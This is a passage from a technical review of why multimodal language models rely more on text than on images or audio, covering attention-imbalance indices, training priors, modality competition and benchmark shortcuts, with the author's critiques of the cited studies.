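If a linear map connects image vectors to text vectors, and the image vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes", the text vectors must add up in the same way. To test this, researchers collected photos for 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Every text model placed the right concept among its ten nearest candidates more than 75 percent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 percent of the time. Some of that difference comes from concepts such as countries, which are hard to show in a photo.

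The condition is not very informative for small sets of concepts. If there are fewer concepts than dimensions, and no vector is a combination of the others, a linear map always exists, but it works like a dictionary and gives no information about concepts outside the set. To test whether a trained connection generalises, Gideoni and colleagues built a version of LLaVA with an encoder trained only on images, and removed selected concepts, including pizza and umbrella, from the image–text training data. The model named these concepts in 21.5 percent of test photos, compared with 87.3 percent after training on the full data. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, so it had evidently picked up much of the pizza's appearance without connecting it to the word.

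The team also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. The more similar an encoder's representations were to the backbone's, the fewer errors the model made on four benchmarks of common visual failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks of visual and spatial reasoning, which suggests that the better-aligned encoders weren't simply better in general. But no experiment raised this similarity in an existing model to see whether its errors went away.

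The claim that scale won't help is also weaker for the accuracy gap than for visual failures in general. Gideoni and colleagues argue that no connection can recover information that one modality lacks, as when the caption "green" does not specify the shade. But the matched-content tests found gaps when both versions contained the information needed to answer.

### Training one form to imitate the other

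Training can also target the representation gap directly. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tried this in *A Failure of Imagination*, using a task on which the usual gap is reversed. A short program draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and the model has to count each shape. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral count the shapes far more accurately from the finished picture than from the program's text. Training on images had not taught these models to picture what a text describes. Their backbones did no better on the text than the text-only models they came from, and probes found no more information about the shapes in their hidden states.

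The repair is self-distillation, in which one copy of a model, the student, learns to imitate another copy, the teacher. The teacher receives the picture and the student receives only the program. Training reduces the distance between their hidden states at the position where the answer begins, averaged over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L\,d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\hat h_{\text{student}}^{(\ell)} - \hat h_{\text{teacher}}^{(\ell)}\right\|^2.$$

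Here $d$ is the length of a hidden state, and the hats mark vectors scaled to length one. During training, neither copy received an instruction to count or any correct answers. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, was trained on at most four shapes at a time but usually beat the original models on programs with up to eight. Its gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples.

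Singh and colleagues call this a proof of concept on one artificial task. Closing the usual gap would require swapping the roles, so that the teacher reads text and the student sees the image. The nearest evidence comes from speech, where rewards for matching the model's own behaviour on typed questions produced only a small part of the gain from Wang and colleagues' TARS method.

### Errors that begin elsewhere

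Some errors occur because a model fails to recognise what is in an image, and others because it doesn't know the relevant fact about it. Vo and colleagues separated the two with questions that require recognising something in a photo and then recalling a fact about it, such as where an insect is native. They removed every question that any of their four models could answer with a blank image, then ran three checks on each model.

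A model counted as recognising the subject if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, the team asked again with the name in the question. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome, as a range over the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
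| Doesn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognises it, and answers correctly only when the question names it | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Recognises it, but answers wrongly either way | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

Only the middle row fits the explanation that the model has the information but can't use it. That row covers a substantial share of the questions, but in many others the model either failed to recognise the subject or appeared not to know the fact. Missing knowledge doesn't add to the accuracy gap, because a model that doesn't know where a moth lives will also fail the typed question.

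Vo and colleagues caution that these labels describe how a model behaves and don't establish causes. Saying yes to "Is this a pale tussock moth?" is easier than naming the moth unprompted, so the middle row may include photos that the model recognised only vaguely. If so, some apparent failures to use encoded information are partly failures of perception.

Probes also had trouble distinguishing facts a model lacked from facts it had but couldn't retrieve. The team took questions on which a model recognised the subject but still answered wrongly, and used probes to predict which ones it would get right once given the subject's name. The best probe scored 53.5, where guessing scored 49.8. Hidden states can reveal where a point lies on a chart, but in these models they gave almost no indication of whether a fact was missing or just not retrieved.

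## Attention spread over many image and sound tokens

Even when a model has encoded what an image shows, it can use that information in its answer only through attention, which is spread over hundreds or thousands of image tokens. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Language Overrules* that this puts images and sound at a disadvantage. Neighbouring patches of a clear sky are almost identical, whereas a question conveys a lot of meaning in a few words. Total attention is fixed, so each token in a long run of similar ones gets little, an effect they call attention dilution. They also name two lesser causes: how designers connect the encoder to the backbone, and tasks that put key facts in the written prompt.

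### Two indices

To measure the imbalance, Wu and colleagues add up the attention that the tokens of an answer pay to the input. Let $A_T$ be the share that goes to text and $A_O$ the share that goes to everything else, so that $A_T + A_O = 1$, and let $|T|$ and $|O|$ be the numbers of text and non-text tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average non-text token:

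$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_O / |O|}.$$

Values above 1 mean that text tokens get more. The 14-to-1 ratio in the painted-banana example is an MDI of 14. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T}{|T| / (|T| + |O|)}.$$

Suppose an input has 50 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, and each group receives half of the attention. Each text token then gets 1 percent and each image token 0.05 percent, so the MDI is 20. Text makes up 4.8 percent of the tokens and gets 50 percent of the attention, so the AEI is 10.5. Both values look like strong text dominance, although the image gets as much total attention as the text.

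The two definitions can be combined to recover the total share of attention that goes to text:

$$A_T = \frac{\mathrm{MDI} - \mathrm{AEI}}{\mathrm{MDI} - 1}.$$

In the example this is 9.5 / 19, or one half. The table shows each model's MDI in its first two, middle two and last two layers, taken from the 2025 version of the paper. The last column applies the formula to the middle layers and is approximate because the published indices are averages over many questions.

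| Model | Input besides text | MDI, early | MDI, middle | MDI, late | Text's total share, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | video | 10.72 | 74.13 | 86.95 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | images | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | images | 1.58 | 10.23 | 17.37 | 73% |
| ChatTS-14B | time series | 1.52 | 4.37 | 3.52 | 88% |
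| Qwen2-Audio-7B | speech | 1.02 | 3.24 | 1.16 | 56% |
| GraphGPT-7B | graphs | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 81% |

The paper reports an MDI of 157.53 for VideoLLaMA3, yet the video as a whole gets about half of that model's attention. GraphGPT is the exception to text dominance, with an MDI below 1. It receives about one graph token for every 30 text tokens, by the same arithmetic. Each graph token draws a lot of attention, but text still gets about four fifths of the total.

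Qwen2.5-VL has a higher MDI than LLaVA, and Wu and colleagues infer that its tighter connection between encoder and backbone makes text more dominant. But by total share of attention, text is less dominant in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL has about 20 image tokens per text token in this test and LLaVA has about 4, and that difference is enough to explain the higher MDI.

They also report that Qwen2.5-VL's AEI falls from 14.24 in the early layers to 1.42 in the late ones. With an MDI of 2.26, an AEI of 14.24 would give text a negative share of the attention, which is impossible. The two AEI values were probably swapped.

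### Repeating the input

Wu and colleagues tested whether token counts cause the imbalance by keeping the text fixed and feeding in the non-text tokens five or ten times. The table shows the late-layer MDI, with text's approximate share of total attention in brackets.

| Model | Once | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 (50%) | 6.73 (42%) | 8.70 (47%) |
| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 (85%) | 9.28 (75%) | 16.25 (73%) |
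| GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 (88%) | 0.69 (94%) | 1.35 (60%) |

The MDI rose every time, and GraphGPT switched from favouring graph tokens to favouring text tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that dominance depends on the number and density of tokens rather than being fixed by pretraining.

Competition for a fixed amount of attention doesn't produce this rise on its own. Within one attention head, if every copy of a token matched the answer's queries as well as the original did, each copy would reduce the attention on text tokens and on the other copies in equal proportion, so the MDI would stay the same. If ten copies together drew only as much attention as the original, the MDI would rise tenfold. The actual increases at ten copies, from 4.6 to 7.5 times, lie between these two cases.

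The experiment shows that the MDI depends on token counts, but not that the models came to rely more on text. Text's total share of attention changed little in Qwen2-Audio and ended lower in all three models. The shares are least reliable where the MDI is close to 1, because small rounding errors have a large effect there.

### Removing tokens

If diluted attention makes models answer worse, removing image tokens should help. Wu and colleagues ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens by the attention they received from the vision encoder's summary token and kept only the top ones. Removing 90 percent of the tokens cut the late-layer MDI from 17.37 to 1.84. Dividing 17.37 by ten gives 1.74, so nearly all of the drop comes from averaging over a tenth as many tokens.

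The first version of the paper reported no accuracy for this test. In the revised version, removing 90 percent of the image tokens cut the late-layer MDI from 15.63 to 3.46, and accuracy differed by less than half a point (33.70 against 33.23 percent). The MDI would have fallen to 1.56 if total attention to the text and to the image had stayed the same. The ratio of total text attention to total image attention therefore more than doubled, and this also had almost no effect on accuracy.

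Further tests compared informed removal, which keeps the most important tokens, with random removal. On 500 questions from MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, accuracy was 73.4 percent with all the image tokens. With a quarter of them it was 73.6 percent after informed removal and 70.6 after random removal. The revised paper's test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about videos also reports the MDI:

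| Video tokens kept | Accuracy | Late-layer MDI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 523.83 |
| Half, informed | 64 | 271.68 |
| Half, random | 58 | 313.70 |

Both methods cut the index by at least 40 percent, but one raised accuracy by three points and the other lowered it by three, so accuracy depended more on which tokens remained than on the balance of attention.

Wu and colleagues also compared questions with different MDI values and found that removing the image reduced accuracy most on the questions with the highest MDI. If a high index meant that the model was ignoring the image, removing it should have mattered least for those questions. One possible explanation is that the model gets the information it needs from a few image tokens and gives the rest almost no attention, which lowers the average per image token without any loss of information. The revised paper acknowledges that attention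 measures don't establish causes and that repeating tokens may change more than their number.

Park, Li and Qiu (2026) found similar evidence in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*. They gave models the same 40 passages as speech, as a picture of a page and as text, each followed by the same question. The table shows how much attention the passage received at the second layer and how many questions each model answered correctly.

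| Model | Form | Tokens | Total attention | Per token | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 of 40 |
| | page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 of 40 |
| | text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 of 40 |
| | page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 of 40 |
| | text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 of 40 |

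In Qwen3-Omni, a text token received about 9 times as much attention as an audio token and 20 times as much as a page token, yet accuracy was almost the same for all three forms of input. The test used forty questions, which is too few to detect a gap of a few points, and measured attention in a single early layer. The results do rule out a large loss of accuracy in proportion to the imbalance in attention.

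Sound is also less repetitive than the dilution account suggests. Park and colleagues discarded audio tokens from recordings of stories 20 to 43 minutes long, keeping those likely to draw the most attention. Qwen3-Omni-30B answered 77.9 percent of questions correctly with all the audio tokens, 73.7 percent with 55 percent of them, 65.2 percent with 35 percent, and 42.8 percent with no audio. Many of the discarded tokens evidently carried information the model could use.

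### What the indices measure

He, Liao and colleagues point out in *Diagnosing the Curse*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, that the MDI also grows with image resolution. An image 896 pixels square has 64 times the area of one 112 pixels square, and a model such as Qwen2.5-VL divides it into about 64 times as many tokens. If the image's total share of attention stays the same, the MDI rises 64-fold even though the model treats the image no differently. He, Liao and colleagues also object to summarising a model by a few layers, which can hide where the bias matters.

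Their replacement, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance, compares inputs with similar numbers of tokens and gives more weight to the layers that contribute to correct answers. On Qwen2.5-VL, the older measures showed text dominance rising sharply at high resolution, but the new measure levelled off, as did the benefit of sharper images. This makes measurements at different resolutions comparable. However, the new measure still relies on attention weights, which don't necessarily show how much the model uses each input.

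A simpler alternative leaves out the token counts. *OPD-V* (2026) divides the total attention to the image by the total attention to text over a whole response. For the example with 50 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, this ratio is 1.

Total attention to text can mislead, because much of it goes to tokens with almost no content. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) found that text took more than 90 percent of the attention. The pattern was similar with a real image, an image of pure noise and no image, and most of the attention went to special tokens, not to the question. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 result that, after the second layer of LLaVA, an image token drew 0.21 percent as much attention as a token of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's input.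 An and colleagues found that text tokens draw much more attention than image or sound tokens even when the text is irrelevant to the question.

A high MDI also does not predict that a model will prefer text. Qwen2.5-VL has a late-layer MDI of 33 on images, but it tended to follow the image in the conflict tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues.

### Shifting attention on purpose

Researchers can test the role of attention directly by changing it while a model answers, and some results favour the imbalance account. *Pay More Attention To Audio* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave audio tokens little attention in its middle layers, and proposed increasing that attention there without further training. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) reported gains of up to 8 points on MMAU, a broad test of audio understanding, from amplifying the effect of the recording in selected layers.

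*A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of changing attention on questions about which sound starts first, ends last or lasts longest. One raised the attention scores of all audio tokens before the softmax, to increase the total attention to audio. The other multiplied those scores by a constant, which sharpens or evens out the attention among the audio tokens. The table shows the average share of wrong answers that each change corrected when applied at both the last token of the prompt and keywords such as "earliest".

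| Model | More attention to all audio | Attention redistributed within the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 15% | 20% (sharpened) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 9% | 20% (evened out) |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that imbalance alone can't explain the errors. Their comparison is imperfect because multiplying the audio scores also changes the total attention that audio receives. The questions have four options, so a wrong answer that switches at random becomes right a third of the time, and a correction rate of 20 percent may partly reflect random switching caused by disrupting the model. Redistributing attention in every layer did lower Audio Flamingo 3's overall accuracy by 8 to 11 points on the three tasks, while redistributing it only in each model's best layer raised average accuracy from 55.9 to 59.1 percent.

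*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies the tendency to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question. It cites earlier findings that the start token and system message often take over 70 percent of all attention. The researchers shifted attention between parts of the input in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Moving it from the system message to the user's question helped most, moving it from the system message to the image came second, and moving it from the question to the image helped least.

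The image's small share of attention is probably not the main problem, because the benefit of giving it more depended on where the attention came from. On BEAF, which asks about objects that someone has edited out of photos, sharing the system message's attention between the image and the question gave 88.4 percent accuracy, while doubling the attention to the image gave 85.7 percent. The pattern held on five of the six benchmarks, but it may not extend beyond yes-or-no questions, where the effect was much stronger than for other kinds of answer.

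### Image keys that don't match

A rival account attributes text dominance to the queries and keys that set the attention weights. A backbone trained on text learns queries and keys that suit words. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unveiling Intrinsic Text Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* that image keys lie outside the region that text keys occupy and therefore score lower. On this view, an image token would get less attention than a word even if the image had only a few tokens.

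They extracted the keys from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the maximum mean discrepancy between image and text keys, which is close to zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. Averaged over layers, models and datasets, the discrepancy was 0.408 between image and text keys, 0.012 between two halves of the image keys and 0.053 between two halves of the text keys, so image and text keys clearly differ. The table lists the discrepancy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, alongside the MDI values that Wu and colleagues measured on a harder version of the same test.

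| | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, key discrepancy | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MDI | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, key discrepancy | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDI | 1.58 | 10.23 | 17.37 |

The text and non-text keys differ most where the attention imbalance is smallest, and in Qwen2.5-VL the discrepancy between them has almost vanished by the layers where the imbalance is largest. A second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, still shows a difference in those layers, so the two sets of keys have not become identical. Even so, mismatched keys seem unlikely to be the main cause of the late imbalance. Zheng and colleagues also measured only the distance between keys, not how well each kind matches the queries, and a key can be far from all the text keys and still match a query well.

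A later version of the paper turns the idea into a training method, MaLoRA, which adds separate small sets of weights for image and text keys and penalises the distance between the two kinds of key. On WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.10 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 70.75 percent after MaLoRA. The penalty alone gave 68.16, a gain of 0.06 points, while the mechanism that chooses between the separate weights gave 69.88 on its own. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalty alone gave a gain of 1.67 points. Closer keys therefore seem to help some models, but most of the gain in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B came from other parts of the method.

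*The Unseen Bias* points to the length of the vectors instead. A layer update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Image vectors enter the backbone much longer than text vectors, so their meaning changes more slowly from layer to layer. This explanation doesn't depend on how many tokens the image has. It would also fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers.

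## What training mostly on text teaches a model to expect

A third explanation of text dominance concerns the training that produced the model's hidden states and attention weights. The backbone usually learns from a vast amount of text before it receives any images or recordings. It then learns about images and sound mostly by predicting words, which it can often do from other words.

*MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias to the training data, the strength of language models compared with other components, and the training objective, but its experiment doesn't test these causes. On four-option exam questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.3 percent normally, 34.9 percent with a blank white picture in place of the image, and 28.7 percent with the image but not the question. Removing the question lowered the score more than removing the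 image, but that could be true of these questions however a model was trained.

### Text first, then words about everything else

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports how much data Xiaomi used to pretrain its two omni-modal models, Flash and Pro. Flash, the smaller model, trained on 26 trillion tokens of text and then on 22 trillion tokens of mixed data with images, video and audio. Pro trained on 27 trillion tokens of text and then on only 3 trillion of mixed data. Text-only data therefore made up 54 percent of Flash's pretraining tokens and 90 percent of Pro's, and the mixed data may also contain text. Comparing the two models' accuracy gaps between text and other inputs would be a useful test of this explanation, although Pro also has more than three times as many parameters.

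The imbalance toward text is in the backbone, while the encoders had plenty of image and audio data. Xiaomi trained the vision encoder on more than 4 trillion image tokens and the component that turns sound into tokens on 20 million hours of audio.

Models trained jointly on several kinds of input often start with text too. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* describes a text-only phase before joint training on text, images and sound.

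Even models that receive images from the start usually learn from them through words. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the standard objective, which counts errors only at text tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the set of positions that hold text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$, including image tokens. An image can lower this loss only by improving the prediction of a later word.

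If 95 percent of the bananas in a set of captioned photos are yellow and the rest are green, a model that ignores the photo and always predicts these odds has an average loss of 0.20 on the colour word. Using the photo can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.20. For a T-shirt that is equally likely to be any of ten colours, the average loss from ignoring the photo is 2.30, so training rewards reading the shirt's colour nearly twelve times as much as reading the banana's. The model may learn to recognise colours well from shirts and still learn that "yellow" is a good guess after "banana".

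### When one input is easier to learn from

A network trained on two kinds of input at once can perform worse than one trained on the better input alone. Huang and colleagues called this modality competition in 2022 and proved, for a simplified network, that joint training can leave the part that handles one input undertrained. This can also happen when neither input is text. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, did worse after joint training than a detector using lidar alone.

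*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the effect for a simple predictor that adds a text part and an image part:

$$\hat y = w_t^\top h_t + w_v^\top h_v, \qquad r = \hat y - y.$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_v$ are the outputs of the text and image branches, $w_t$ and $w_v$ are weights, and $r$ is the error. With a squared-error loss, the signal that trains the image branch is proportional to $r\,w_v$. If the text branch learns quickly, $r$ shrinks towards zero and the image branch stops learning, even if it still performs poorly.

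In an invented example, a network should output 1 when its text feature is 3 and its image feature is 1. Either feature alone could produce this output. Both weights start at zero, and every training step changes each weight in proportion to the error times its feature. The text weight grows three times as fast as the image weight, and because the text feature is also three times as large, its contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. When the error reaches zero, the text supplies 0.9 of the output and the image supplies 0.1. Without the text, the network outputs 0.1 instead of 1.

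The image branch learns less only on examples that the text alone can solve. If an answer depends on the image, the error stays high and the image branch keeps learning. A pretrained backbone might make the problem worse, since it can predict many words before joint training, but the proofs concern small networks and don't establish this for large ones.

Later work has tried to keep one modality from dominating training. *MILES* (2025) measures each modality's contribution after every pass through the data and lowers the learning rate of the dominant one. This adjustment may come too late, because *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that joint training can pass through an early phase in which only one modality matters, and that rebalancing the updates can't fully undo the resulting bias. Modalities also compete in large models that generate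 images. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) attributes this competition to noise, since the updates computed from images often vary far more from batch to batch than those computed from text.

Training on one modality can also improve a model's performance on another. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers from Meta and Oxford trained many small models under controlled conditions. Learning to generate natural photos made a model slightly worse at predicting text, while learning to generate plain coloured backgrounds made it slightly better. The effect depended heavily on the architecture. When text and images shared all the network's weights, training on both reduced performance on each. When each had its own feed-forward weights, which process tokens one at a time, joint training improved performance.

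More text also improved the models' image skills. With image data fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text raised accuracy on every group of visual questions. In other runs, each with a trillion tokens in total, average visual accuracy was 32.7 percent when text made up a tenth of the data, 38.1 percent at seven tenths and 35.8 percent at nine tenths. The run with the most text beat the run with the least despite having a ninth as much image data. A large share of text doesn't harm image understanding by itself, although these runs measured visual accuracy, not the gap between text and images.

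### The blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied what happens inside a model when its language prior is wrong. They gave ten vision-language models 493 pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana. For the banana, they used the logit lens to compare the scores of "blue" and "yellow" at every layer, and recorded the first layer from which "blue" stayed ahead.

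The table shows the average depth of that crossover as a share of the network, and how often the true colour still led at the last layer. The last column compares how strongly the model encoded the altered colour in pictures where that colour led and in pictures where it didn't. The researchers measured this strength as the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and those for a normal yellow one, at a layer before the crossover.

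| Model | Crossover depth | True colour leads at the end | Encoding strength, right ÷ wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 91% | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% | 96% | 1.00 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 0.81 |

Models encoded the true colour about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. A randomly chosen correct answer had stronger encoding than a randomly chosen wrong one 52.8% of the time (an AUC of 0.528), where chance is 50%. Linear probes could also read the colour a tenth of the way through the network, about equally well for correct and wrong answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that these models perceive the colour but the prior then overrides it, a failure they call arbitration.

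The distance measure is crude because it captures any difference between two sets of hidden states, not just colour. The sorting into right and wrong answers is also questionable. InternVL2-8B favours the true colour in only 58 percent of the 493 pictures, but in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, chosen at random, its accuracy before any intervention is 83.6 percent. The sorting apparently counts many correct answers as wrong, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

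The team also reports that the final score margin between the two colours predicts a model's success, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This is nearly true by definition, because the colour with the higher final score counts as the model's choice.

In a causal test, copying hidden states from the run on a yellow banana into the run on a blue one flipped the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60 to 84 percent of cases, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. This shows that the image tokens determine the answer, but it reveals little about the prior, because the copied states came from a picture of a banana that really was yellow. In a more relevant test, shifting the hidden states in early layers in the direction that separates altered pictures from normal ones raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models, so the prior can be weakened a little without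 retraining.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, measured the strength of the prior directly. Their models had to fill a blank in a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The prior score is

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat w \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat w \mid \text{text}) + P(w^* \mid \text{text})},$$

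where $\hat w$ is the word the model picks from the caption alone and $w^*$ is the correct word. If the caption alone gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.15, the score is 0.8. Across 2,839 examples, a higher score went with more wrong completions in all five models tested. This is a correlation, and captions with strong priors may be harder for other reasons.

Fang and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions about each picture. When Gemma 3 4B had kept a wrong word despite the picture, it correctly answered yes to 87.5 percent of questions like "Are the women playing soccer?" but correctly answered no to only 16.1 percent of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" A tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern, but it can't explain everything, because Gemma answered 59.8 percent of the second kind correctly when it had used the picture to correct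 its word.

### Questions that words can answer

If the words of a training question give away the answer, a model can get it right without using the image or recording. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is common in audio data. The team built 571,118 multiple-choice training questions, mostly from captioned recordings, and gave them to three audio models with 30 seconds of silence in place of each recording. At least two of the three models were right on 54.8 percent of the questions, compared with 15.6 percent expected from independent guessing among four options. The share ranged from 75.5 percent in one source dataset to 26.7 percent in another, whose questions are about the order and timing of sounds.

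Training seems to make some models better at guessing answers without hearing the recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight audio-language models on three benchmarks, with and without the recordings, and also tested the text models they were built on. On MMAU, the audio models averaged 68.6 percent with the recordings and 44.6 percent without them, while the text models averaged 37.4 percent. One question can be answered from its wording alone, because it asks for the source of "the moo sound".

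The models behind the average fall into two groups. When tested without audio, DeSTA-2.5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio scored within half a point of their backbones, while Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9 percent against its backbone's 45.5, and Voxtral 39.6 against 23.0. Voxtral's backbone was below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so some of that gain may come from handling the question format better. The comparison includes everything that changed during audio training, so it can't isolate the effect of the data.

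Foo and colleagues emphasise that the models keep 60 to 72 percent of their scores without any audio. Those figures include lucky guesses. When only points above chance are counted, the models keep 45 percent of their score on MMAU, 42 percent on MMAU-Pro and 29 percent on MMAR. Some newer benchmark papers include this no-audio baseline. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of medical audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 60.5 percent with the recordings and 38.1 percent without them.

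A text-only model can also outperform multimodal models on video. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared models on intent detection, which means working out what a speaker is doing, such as thanking, joking or complaining. The two datasets contained clips with text, video and audio. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the text alone, scored 82.9 and 65.2 percent, while the best multimodal model scored 72.8 and 58.6 percent.

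That model is far smaller than Mistral, so the two differ in size as well as modality. BERT, a small text-only model, scored 70.8 percent on the first dataset, two points below the best multimodal model. Video and sound therefore raised the score slightly, but much less than a stronger language model did. The team estimates that more than 90 percent of the clips in each dataset need text to be classified correctly, and that text alone is enough for 70 percent of the first dataset and 58 percent of the second.

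Relying on the words is often reasonable here, since someone who says "thank you" is usually thanking someone. But words alone can mislead when tone and expression matter, as in a playful "I hate you too!" When Mullick and colleagues removed the clips they judged biased towards text, less than 30 percent of the first dataset remained, and every model's accuracy fell sharply. Some of that fall was inevitable, because they had removed many of the easiest examples.

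In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) measured how much 23 visual question benchmarks depend on the image and on the question. They gave models the right question with an image from another example, then the right image with a question from another example, and then swapped both to get a random baseline. The answer options never changed. Most results come from a majority vote of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

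With the wrong image, the models still beat the random baseline by 34.9 points on AI2D (questions about diagrams), 26 on GQA (questions about photos) and 17.5 on ScienceQA. Benchmark designers have tried for years to remove such shortcuts, for example by pairing each question in VQAv2 with two images that have different answers.

Some benchmarks overcorrected, letting models guess answers from the image and the options alone. On MMBench, models given the right image and the wrong question beat the random baseline by 41 points. For example, a picture of two animals next to the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory" makes the question easy to guess. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs overall. Two of them, MME and POPE, ask both yes and no questions about the same image, so a model needs the image and the question to answer correctly.

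Madaan and colleagues studied tests rather than training data, so their results show which shortcuts raise scores but not where models learned them. Several of these benchmarks also reward favoring the non-text input, which is a reason to check for both biases before attributing a high score to either input.

### Changing the training

If a long text-only phase causes text dominance, introducing images earlier should reduce it. The Meta and Oxford researchers varied the length of that phase from zero to 800 billion tokens, in runs of a trillion tokens each, and accuracy on most visual questions fell steeply as the phase got longer. But the remaining tokens in each run were half text and half image data, so the run with no text-only phase included 500 billion tokens of image data and the run with the longest phase only 100 billion. That difference could explain the decline even if timing had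 no effect.

In a second experiment, every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after text-only phases of different lengths. The longer the text-only phase, the smaller the outputs of the feed-forward weights for images, and the less attention text tokens gave to image tokens. The researchers call this vision laziness. The experiment is good evidence that early text training changes how a model later processes images. It doesn't establish that the change makes answers worse, since a better-prepared backbone might need a smaller contribution from the image weights.

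The fairest comparison of accuracy used two 13.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on two trillion tokens with the same total amount of image data. One received images from the start and the other only after 60 percent of training. The early model averaged 41.42 percent on visual questions, 0.76 points higher than the late one. It also scored 1.08 points higher on text questions, so there is no sign that early images shifted the balance away from text.

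In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together from the start, without a pretrained encoder. They estimate that a model given 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens needs about 17 percent more computing power than a text-only model to predict text equally well. Their models kept their text skills across 16 benchmarks and improved at spatial reasoning in pure text, but the study did not measure text dominance. A unified design also does not guarantee a small accuracy gap. NEO, which processes images without a separate encoder, had the largest loss on pictures of text in VISTA-Bench.

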